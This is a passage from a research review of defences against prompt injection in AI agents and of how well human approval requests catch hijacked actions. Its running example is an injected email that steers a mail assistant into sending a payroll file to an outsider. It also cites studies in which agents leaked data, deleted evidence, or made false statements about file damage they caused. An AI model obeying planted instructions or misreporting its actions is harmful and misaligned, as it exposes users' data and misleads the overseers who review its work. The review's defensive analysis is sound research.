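| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the ordinary agent without them. Many of the failures in banking were by design, because the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o mixed up the variable names. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it acts, used the variables better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

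The security result depends heavily on the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, which guaranteed that the labels were right for this benchmark. An operator labelling a real mail system would not know in advance which fields attackers will use. The count of zero successful attacks also leaves out three cases that AgentDojo had scored as successes against FIDES. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and discounted any in which the policy had permitted the action or the attack had altered only text.

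### ROPE and the origin of each value

ROPE fixes a policy in advance and leaves the plan open. Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the user's request and decides where each sensitive detail of a tool call may come from, such as the recipient of a payment. The router sees no untrusted text. When the agent proposes a call that would change something or send data out, ordinary code looks for each of these details in the sources its rule accepts. Ma and colleagues recognise three kinds of trusted source:

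- the user's request and account identity
- messages from an authenticated sender whom the user named
- the user's own records, such as a log of past orders

In one test, the agent had to download a document that Lily had shared by email, summarise it and send her the summary. DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request, guessed Lily's address before reading her email. It then blocked the correct address and let the summary go to the guessed one. ROPE's router named Lily as a source, so the code accepted the address found in her authenticated email.

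Across four models on AgentDyn, static attacks succeeded against ROPE in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. Adaptive attacks barely raised the success rate, probably because rewording a message doesn't change who wrote it. GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of the 60 tasks without a defence, 22 with ROPE, 11 with DRIFT and 4 with Progent. The model that lost the least performance with ROPE kept 84% of its undefended score.

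Ma and colleagues also replaced the router with fixed policies to see how much it contributed. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Rule for sensitive details | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful static attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Must appear in the user's request | 18.3% | 0% |
| Fixed defaults for each tool | 25.0% | 0% |
| Chosen for each task by the router | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| May come from anything in the environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |

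The router in this test was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the agent it protected. With three cheaper routers, the agent completed between 20.0% and 23.3% of tasks, and attacks succeeded in 1.6% to 5.8% of cases. The fixed defaults beat all three on both measures, so on this evidence an operator without a strong router would do better to use the fixed defaults.

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026) report in *SPILLWAY* that attacks got past ROPE in three of seven groups of tasks, even with Opus 4.8 as the router, but did not get past their own system in any of them. SPILLWAY needs no router because it accepts a destination if a tool returned it in a structured field, such as an email's sender. But it also deletes text that looks like an instruction, and one of its rules matches AgentDojo's standard attack template, so its score against that template is weak evidence of how well it stops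 attacks that look different.

### What PlanTERS can prove

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) presents PlanTERS, a framework for proving or refuting claims about agents that fix a plan first. PlanTERS compares each agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same policy check, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn no private facts from it beyond those the reference agent would also reveal.

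Suppose Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who plants an instruction to send the calendar learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed, so PlanTERS accepts this. If the assistant also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, PlanTERS reports a leak, because the reference agent never sends it.

The main theorem is that an agent is secure, whatever its plan, if a policy check withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives them back. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call and that when the model obeys an injection does not depend on private data. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing.

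PlanTERS covers 25 small example agents. It finds 10 secure and 9 leaky, and the other 6 depend on conditions such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Several of the "secure" verdicts apply only to the attack in the example. These verdicts bear most directly on the designs above:

| Example agent | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Loses its web tool on reading an email | Secure |
| Loses its sending tool only after the email has entered its context | Can leak data it already held |
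| Two models, no labels | Leaks |
| Two models with labels like CaMeL's | Secure if refusals are hidden from the attacker, but also refuses the honest reply |
| The same labels, with a plan that branches on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks |
| Spotlighting | Leaks unless the model respects the marking |

The branching agent leaks private information because its labels track data but not the choices that depend on it. Its plan sends a "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined model's answer. The check allows both because neither number is private, but planted text can make the answer depend on the user's notes, so the number sent reveals something about them. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to close this gap, but Dongol leaves that mode for future work. Costa and colleagues accept the same limitation in FIDES because preventing the leak would mean blocking most useful actions once the agent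 has read anything private.

PlanTERS does not cover agents that choose every call as they go, which includes the ordinary agent loop. Such an agent has no plan made before it first reads untrusted text, so the reference agent has nothing to run. PlanTERS also deals only with leaks, so a "secure" agent might still delete a file or make a payment for an attacker.

Dongol used Claude Code to help write the proofs and checked them with Isabelle, a proof checker. As with the defence trilemma, the proofs' assumptions may not hold for a real product. One assumption is that a new session clears everything the model retains from untrusted text, which is false for an agent that saves notes. Another is that attackers can't write to trusted sources, so a calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders can't count as trusted.

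### What these designs leave open

Some tasks can't be planned until the agent has read something untrusted, and researchers disagree about how common these tasks are. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that a mail assistant's choice of steps should depend on untrusted data. AgentDojo's office tasks are consistent with that view, but its banking and Slack tasks are not. In AgentDyn, 30 of the 60 requests omit a detail that the agent has to find, and 8 don't specify the action at all, as when a user tells the agent to follow the instructions in John's email.

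In AgentDyn, one user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill using the instructions on the bill. The supplier's account number appears only on the bill, and an attacker who could alter the bill could replace it. ROPE refuses the payment because the real number and a replacement would both come from the bill, so it cannot tell them apart by origin. With no attacker present, there were 96 runs in which ROPE blocked something and the task failed, and 83 of them included this kind of refusal.

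False content in a permitted answer also gets through. A planted instruction can make FIDES's quarantined model return an empty summary, and CaMeL's labels would not stop the mail assistant from reporting a false payment deadline. Of the 51 static attacks that succeeded against ROPE on the two benchmarks, 23 did harm through the agent's reply to its user, for example by recommending the attacker's hotel. Another 21 did harm through content sent to a legitimate destination, including a phishing link sent to a colleague. Only the remaining 7 involved a sensitive detail that the user had left to untrusted text.

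Wrong labels can undo the protection without any visible failure. If an operator forgets to list a tool's payment field as sensitive, ROPE will not check it. If a criminal breaks into Lily's mail account and sends a message from it, ROPE will accept the message as hers.

When a check blocks a call that the user may want, the system can refuse the call or ask the user. CaMeL can ask for approval, and an operator could add the same step to FIDES or ROPE. With no attacker present, ROPE blocked one or more calls in at least 96 of 411 runs. If each block produced an approval request, users would face requests in almost a quarter of these runs. In the electricity bill example, the user would have to judge whether an unfamiliar account number was genuine.

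The scope of an approval also matters. In PlanTERS, approving the use of a tool left the agent open to a leak, while approving one exact message prevented the leak unless the attacker could observe timing.

### Whether products use them

Sophos makes the clearest statement on adoption in its sponsored SC Media article, which claims that no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. The article lists Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, and says nobody has built a version of CaMeL fit for production. Sophos sells security products and uses this gap to argue for measures that companies can take now. The claim is plausible but not established, because all the examples are general or coding agents and companies don't always publish how their office assistants work.

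The idea does have narrower uses. For example, Anthropic's rule against Claude following links inside fetched pages depends on where a link came from. Microsoft has released FIDES's code and a tutorial, though this doesn't show that any of its products run it.

Adoption would also require changes outside the model. A mail provider, for example, would have to pass each message's verified sender to the agent's software, which would have to keep that label attached until the tool call. Ma and colleagues say that real platforms already hold much of this information but that coverage is uneven. Files and web pages are harder to label because anyone may have written part of one. ROPE treats the whole page as untrusted unless it can trace all of it to an authenticated source.

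## What the human reviewer is asked and shown

When a policy check cannot settle whether the user wants an action, the agent can stop and ask. Many products ask without having such a check. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April and found approval requests in 15. Researchers rely on the user's judgement less often. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, and only three had the user decide during the task whether an action broke the rules. Four of the five commercial agents they tried in May and June did this at least some of the time.

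Wang, Li and Tian treat the industry's choice as large-scale evidence that people are a more reliable safeguard than an automated judge. The numbers don't show this, since a company may add approval requests simply because they are easy to build. Anthropic's later switch to auto mode for most Claude Code plans is evidence against the claim. The survey's stronger argument is that some decisions depend on facts only the user has. If a user writes "fix this bug", no model can tell from those words alone which files the user doesn't want changed.

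### What triggers a request

Some products can request approval before every action, as Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI does in its restricted mode. OpenAI's coding agent Codex requests approval when an action would reach outside its sandbox. Other products do so when a command matches one on a list of dangerous commands, when software rates the action as risky, or when the user's rules require it.

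Mail assistants often have separate permissions for reading and writing. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, Claude's Gmail connector sets its reading tools to "Always allow" and its writing and deleting tools to "Needs approval" by default. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* confirms that Claude asks by default before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's settings range from always asking to allowing all actions, with intermediate options for reading and for low-risk actions.

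A setting's name does not always match what the product does. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft without asking. The browser's log marked the call as needing no approval. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would expect to be asked.

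They found a larger gap in ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser. Agent mode had no permission settings for the browser, so the user could not approve or refuse individual actions. ChatGPT opened Gmail in this mode without a permission prompt, although its ordinary chat mode would have shown one.

### One request in the mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant has the usual defaults, which allow reading and require approval for sending. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, and the stranger's message hijacks the assistant. A request would then go through these steps:

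1. The assistant reads the messages, then finds and opens the payroll file. These are reading actions, so the user sees no request.
2. The model proposes an email to the outside address with the file attached. The software recognises a sending action and holds the call.
3. The software stores the tool's name, the recipient, the text and the attachment, and shows the request to the reviewer.
4. The reviewer allows or refuses the email.
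5. If the reviewer allows it, the software executes the stored call. If not, it tells the agent that the reviewer refused.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for connecting agents to company software, describes this procedure from the third step onwards. A permission policy specifies the approver, who might be the user or a member of staff. While waiting for approval, the agent can tell the user that it is waiting or do other work. The software then resumes from the stored copy, so the email sent is exactly the one the reviewer approved.

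If the reviewer refuses, the payroll file isn't sent, but the file and the stranger's message both stay in the assistant's context. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent also receives the approver's reason, which it can pass on to the user. The reason is useful after an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong address, because the agent can correct it and continue. If the user suspects a hijacking, ending the session is safer, because the planted text could still affect what the assistant does next.

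### What the reviewer can answer

The most common requests let the reviewer allow or refuse an action, with an option to remember the answer. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists buttons to deny an action, allow it once, or allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account. Some requests also offer "Always allow". Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes a choice between allowing one action and every action on a website, and calls the first option the safest.

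A few products let the reviewer do more than approve or refuse an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer edit an action before approving it, so a user could correct an email's recipient without refusing the email. Devin lets reviewers comment on its plan.

A user who chooses "always" approves actions that nobody has proposed yet. If the user permanently allows sending after the assistant has answered a colleague, the stranger's message tomorrow will not trigger an approval request. If the user allowed sending only to that colleague's address, the assistant would still need approval for the payroll email. Wang, Li and Tian call the gradual widening of permissions "scope creep" and found few products that show users how much they have allowed over a session.

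Users may also want to take a permission back. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents generally let users do this, while only six of the 21 research proposals clearly did. The main exception among the commercial agents was Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. After letting it delete files in a folder, the researchers found no way to withdraw that permission within the app. A new session started without the permission, but the old session kept it and could use it if the user returned.

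### What the request displays

Wang, Li and Tian sorted approval requests by how much they show:

| What the reviewer sees | Examples |
|---|---|
| A bare question about whether to allow the action | The general-purpose agent Manus; ChatGPT Actions, which call outside services |
| The raw command or tool call | Claude Code, for commands |
| The command and an explanation of its risk | Gemini CLI, when it asks for wider permissions |
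| The changes, line by line | Claude Code, for file edits; Devin, for finished code |
| An outline of the plan | Devin, before it starts work |
| A summary that the reviewer can expand | GitHub Copilot's agent mode |

The paper concludes that the most common request, a single line of raw command text, gives the reviewer the least information. According to its own list, a bare question gives even less, though the most informative displays do come with the rarer kinds of request. A programmer may be able to judge a raw command, but most other users can't.

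*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex asked for approval of a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the result. It also offered to stop asking about that editing command in future. The effect was a one-word change, which would have been much easier to approve or refuse than the code.

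Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

The example comes from a study of 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched on a "YOLO mode" that stops the agent from asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval request gave the user too little information.

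These reports mostly concern accidents and product flaws, not attacks. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated harm, and 49 describe attacks that someone had shown to be possible. Prompt injection was a cause in only 21. The study provides little evidence of how often reviewers approve hijacked actions. It also can't establish a failure rate for review in general, because people rarely report bad actions they refused. But an automatically approved action gets no human review whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused it, and an unclear request is no easier to judge when an attacker is involved.

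### What a reviewer needs to recognise a hijacked action

To catch the payroll email, the user needs to see the recipient and the attachment, because an outside address and a file the user never mentioned are enough to raise suspicion. ChatGPT's request to send an email can show this kind of detail. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter clicked "Details", read the exact message and clicked "Allow". A user in a hurry might skip "Details" and not read the message.

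An action can look harmless even when the reviewer sees exactly what it is. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Later the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, but the file contains the raw invoice rows that the user wanted to keep private. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to know what went into the file and remember the user's restriction. An employee who reviews someone else's task may never have seen that restriction.

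The proposed request puts the missing facts on one screen. It quotes the user's restriction, lists the exact tool, file and recipient, and states the combined effect, which is that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement. The request leaves the reviewer to decide whether the action breaks the restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested this design against three simpler ones with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that violated the user's instructions.

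| What the request showed | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

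Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the new arrangement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The better-informed groups took about twice as long over each decision as the group with the short description and refused a few more legitimate actions.

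Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful actions. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, the new arrangement did no better than the log, and people approved 7 of 30 with each. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The statement of the combined effect can also be wrong. It comes from monitoring software that tracks which files went into which others. In a separate test on 120 violations, this software caught 107, missed seven and reported too little evidence to decide on six. A reviewer who trusts the statement may look less closely when the software has missed something. Hossain and colleagues did not test whether people notice deliberately false statements, but they recommend doing so.

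The software records tool calls directly and never uses the agent's description of them, because a hijacked agent's account of its own actions is unreliable. Agents that nobody has attacked can also give unreliable accounts. Among the file-damage reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and made false statements about what had happened in 11%.

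The origin of the instruction would often be the most useful fact to show. If the request showed that a stranger's email had prompted the proposal to send the payroll file, few users would need to know anything else. But an ordinary agent's software can record only that the model read the stranger's message before proposing to send the file, not whether the message caused the proposal. By the end of an inbox summary, the model has read dozens of messages, so a warning that it had read something untrusted would appear on nearly every request.

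A system that tracks the origin of data, such as CaMeL or ROPE, can trace the recipient's address to a particular source, such as the user's address book or a stranger's email, and an approval request could display that source beside the address. None of the 21 products that Wang, Li and Tian surveyed gave users a feature for labelling data by trust or origin. Salesforce attaches labels inside its platform, but users don't see them. The survey suggests that people find it natural to judge an action's risk but not a source's trustworthiness. This may be true of abstract labels, but a note that an address came from an unknown sender's email would require much less judgment from the user.

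On this evidence, some current products show the reviewer an email's recipient and content. Several show changes to files, but when the agent runs a program, they often show only the command. Neither survey describes a product that shows the reviewer where the agent's instruction came from.

### Approving a plan

An agent can also ask once for approval of a whole plan. Devin does this before it starts work, then has a person review the finished code. In ACE, a research design, the reviewer makes one decision on an outline of the task.

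To summarize the inbox, the assistant would plan to read the messages and write a summary. If the user approves this plan before the assistant opens any mail, and ordinary code then enforces it, the payroll attack fails, as it would under Progent. The user answers one question, whether to approve the plan, without having to judge a suspicious email.

Both conditions matter. A plan the assistant makes after reading the inbox may already include the attacker's steps. If no software enforces the plan, the user has approved only a description of what the assistant is supposed to do. Michael and Roesner don't count ACE's enforcement as deterministic, because a language model writes new enforcement code for each task.

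Plans also leave out details. A user who approves "reply to the customer" hasn't seen the reply, and one who approves "do what is on Alice's to-do list" hasn't seen the list. For such tasks, the user would also have to approve some individual actions, or check the result, as Devin's reviewers do.

### Drafts that a person sends

In a draft-only design, the agent has no tools for sending anything out. A mail assistant, for example, can read messages and write drafts, but only the user can send them. Claude's Gmail connector used to be close to this design. It could manage an inbox but not send mail, 9to5Google reported when Anthropic added sending. Organisations can still choose this design by letting Claude search and summarise email but blocking it from sending, and individual users cannot override the block.

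If the hijacked assistant can't send email, it can still open the payroll file and draft a reply to the stranger that includes the file's contents, but the reply stays in the drafts folder unless the user finds and sends it. An approval request protects less against inattention, because one careless click on "Allow" sends the email, and clicking "Always allow" also stops later requests. But a user who sends a batch of drafts without reading them loses this extra protection.

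The design works only if the assistant has no other way to send data out, such as a tool that loads web pages. It also makes more work for the user.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a similar arrangement for files. The agent works as usual, but its changes don't reach the real files until the user reviews and accepts them. The user sees which files the agent changed, deleted or renamed, and doesn't have to interpret its commands. YoloFS shows the agent the same information. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS and needed less from the user.

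Holding back changes does not help with leaks, because reading a secret cannot be undone. YoloFS therefore still prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, so unlike a typical mail assistant, it could stop the payroll attack before the file reached the model.

Draft-only designs do not prevent false or slanted summaries. A user who reads the false payment deadline may make the payment themselves. In the customer-service department, the assistant might summarise a long correspondence and draft a reply that grants a refund. If the summary wrongly says that a manager promised the refund, an employee who checks the draft only against the summary will find nothing wrong.

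The reviewer needs to be able to open the original messages. Anthropic says that Claude's answers cite the emails they draw on, so a user could open the source of the deadline and see that a stranger wrote it. Citations help less when the summary leaves something out, because the user would have to read the inbox to find it. In the Gray Swan scenario, for example, the attacker wanted to keep a contract deadline from the user.

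## How well people catch a hijacked agent

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment only had to judge requests, whereas a user waiting for an inbox summary is busy with something else and may never have seen a hostile request.

Researchers know less about how well that user would catch a hijacked agent. One large study gave people agents that the researchers had hijacked. Other studies tested people on related problems, such as bugs, deceptive websites, dangerous commands and overreach, where an agent does more than its user asked without an attacker causing it.

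### People who used hijacked agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with hijacked agents. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers classed five of the nine attacks as indirect prompt injection, including a hidden note in a CV that changed how the agent ranked the candidates. The other four tampered with the agent's memory or tools. One of these was the email attack, although it also began with a hostile email. It made the agent send out private information and delete the evidence.

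The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about attacks. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each participant had seen one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a reminder beside every answer, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Participants noticed something 8.6% of the time with the notice, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. Fewer could say what had happened, 2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert.

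| Task | Type of attack | Noticed with a notice at the start | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a cover letter | Indirect prompt injection | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answering a question from web pages | Indirect prompt injection | 9.8% | 50% |
| Choosing transport for a trip | Altered tool description | 7.9% | 15% |
| Reviewing and answering email | Tampering with memory | 9.3% | 15% |

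Li and colleagues present 8.6% as a share of participants. But they also report that 85 people, or 28% of the sample, noticed an attack, so the rates are probably shares of tasks. They give the size of the alert group as 99 in one place and 60 in another, so each figure in the last column would be based on only 20 to 33 people.

The alert helped most where people could check the output quickly, as with a badly written letter. It helped much less with email, where they had to work out which messages were genuine. These results may overstate how well the alert works, because the researchers had planted the attacks and knew what counted as suspicious. A real product would need a detector to trigger the alert, so users would get no alert for attacks the detector missed.

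Knowing that a task was risky did not help much either. Participants rated the medical report as the most dangerous task, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. Some who missed an attack said the warnings had made them feel safer. Software professionals noticed attacks slightly less often than other users (6.8% against 9.6% with the notice). Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox", but the gap could easily be due to chance.

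This study measured whether people noticed an attack while using an agent, but they did not have to allow or refuse the agent's email before it was sent. A limited search of research papers found no experiment in which people judged individual approval requests from an agent hijacked by a real injection, though one may exist. Some research on approval requests has no human participants. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), for example, used 15 language models in place of human approvers.

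One small test had a better result. The agent in *VerificAgent* (2025) keeps a file of lessons for later tasks, and the researchers made 60 attempts to slip harmful rules into it. Thirteen got past two automated checks, and human reviewers then found and removed all 13. But these reviewers were reading a list of standing rules, some openly dangerous, and had no unfinished task to return to. With only 13 cases, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 21%.

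### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic came closer to the real approval task when it compared human reviewers with auto mode, its classifier for Claude Code's tool calls. It had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which Claude asked for permission as usual. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced a routine request with a dangerous command. According to Hyrax's *Claude Code auto mode default August 14*, the testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

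The researchers inserted the command themselves, so this was not a test of prompt injection. But a person reviewing a hijacked agent would face much the same situation, in which a dangerous action appears among harmless ones and nothing else seems wrong.

Testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain only part of this drop, because the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the faster and less careful ones. Paid testers may also take less care than people working on their own files. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Even so, the real catch rate would have to be much higher than the measured 13.6% for human review to be adequate protection.

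### Actions that look helpful

People did better in an experiment that involved no attacker, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

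Yan compared three ways of giving an agent permission to act. One group of participants approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

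| Who decides | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the participant was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| A model, which refers some actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules offered the least protection, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreach. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. The experiment doesn't show why they approved more than the other groups, but they may have felt that their rules were already protecting them.

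Approval depended heavily on how an action looked. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, about a third let it read their bank transactions, and 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since someone might be glad of a phone call they hadn't asked for, and the money and data were imaginary. But the pattern suggests people are more likely to approve a hijacked action if it resembles ordinary help.

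### Finished work that looks right

A reviewer who checks drafts or finished work has to find any fault without a request that draws attention to it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this using bugs in code. Their 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the provided tests in two others. In the remaining two, the code passed the tests but had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

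Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the work at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to say when they need help.

The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code rather than checking it.

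A visible failure made people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty.

A false payment deadline in an inbox summary is also a silent defect, because the summary reads normally and no test fails.

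Supervising an agent can also help people avoid deception. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 people on websites with 16 kinds of deceptive design, such as boxes ticked in advance and hidden terms. Each person did eight tasks alone. For another eight, they watched a recording of OpenAI's web agent Operator and could pause it or skip ahead to show that they disagreed. This problem is related to prompt injection but not the same, because the sites manipulated visitors through layout and wording and contained no planted instructions for an agent.

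Supervisors avoided the deception more often than people working alone for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. (Tang and colleagues claim an improvement in 14, which seems to count the ties.) For example, 80% of supervisors avoided the pre-ticked boxes, compared with 33% of people working alone. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, and the supervisors' better results are partly due to Operator, which the researchers had chosen because it was the most resistant of the agents they tested.

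Supervisors often stopped the agent without recognising the deception, because it had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Their attention also narrowed to what the agent was doing, and several never saw the alternatives to the product it had picked. Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. But when the agent asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order, they almost always examined what it was about to do.

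### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. Older research helps explain it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that people pay less attention to a warning each time it is repeated (habituation), and that they monitor an automated system less closely when they are busy with other tasks (part of automation complacency). Dissanayake and colleagues add that reliable systems encourage this complacency. Someone using a coding agent faces both problems, because the same kind of request keeps appearing while they are trying to work.

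Many software developers say they don't read an agent's permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds to review requests defeats the purpose of working faster.

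Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds, the figure ranged from 21% for reading secret files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. A developer can therefore carefully check all the code an agent writes and still approve a command that leaks a password, because the leak leaves no trace in the code.

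Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more careful either. Of these developers, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Neither survey involved prompt injection, and both relied on people's own accounts, which probably make them sound more careful than they are.

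In normal use, hostile requests are also very rare. Suppose a reviewer sees 5,000 harmless requests for every hostile one (the ratio is invented). A reviewer who clicks "Allow" without reading anything would then make the right choice 5,000 times out of 5,001. With the clearest design in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, the reviewer would spend about 46 hours reading harmless requests for each hostile one, and would still have almost a one-in-four chance of approving the hostile request. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision, which would reduce the reading time to about 11 hours.

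Reviewers are also unlikely to learn caution from experience. Each harmless request they approve unread saves time and has no bad result. If they approve the payroll email, they may see no sign that anything went wrong, so even that mistake may not make them careful again.

Most of the experiments don't reproduce this rarity. Half of the actions in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, as were 7 of the 18 in Yan's. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, and they caught a much smaller share than participants in the other two experiments. This is consistent with rarity making people miss things, but the testers were also busy coding and the actions were different, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to rarity.

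### What usage records show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, compared with an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that manual review can become a habit.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If nearly every request is harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve nearly every one. Hyrax points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, and infers that they read plans but click through individual requests. This is suggestive, but people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another way to write the program. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence because the right answer was known.

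Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's study of its own usage records, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted Claude in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. New users let Claude run a whole session without approvals about 20% of the time, and the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder noted, however, that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

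Interruptions may be a good way to supervise the quality of an agent's work. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey mostly stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason. These three common problems develop over several steps, which gives the user time to notice. The assistant sends the payroll email in a single step, and interrupting it afterwards won't bring the email back. The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is therefore weak evidence of whether experienced users would stop a hijacked agent.

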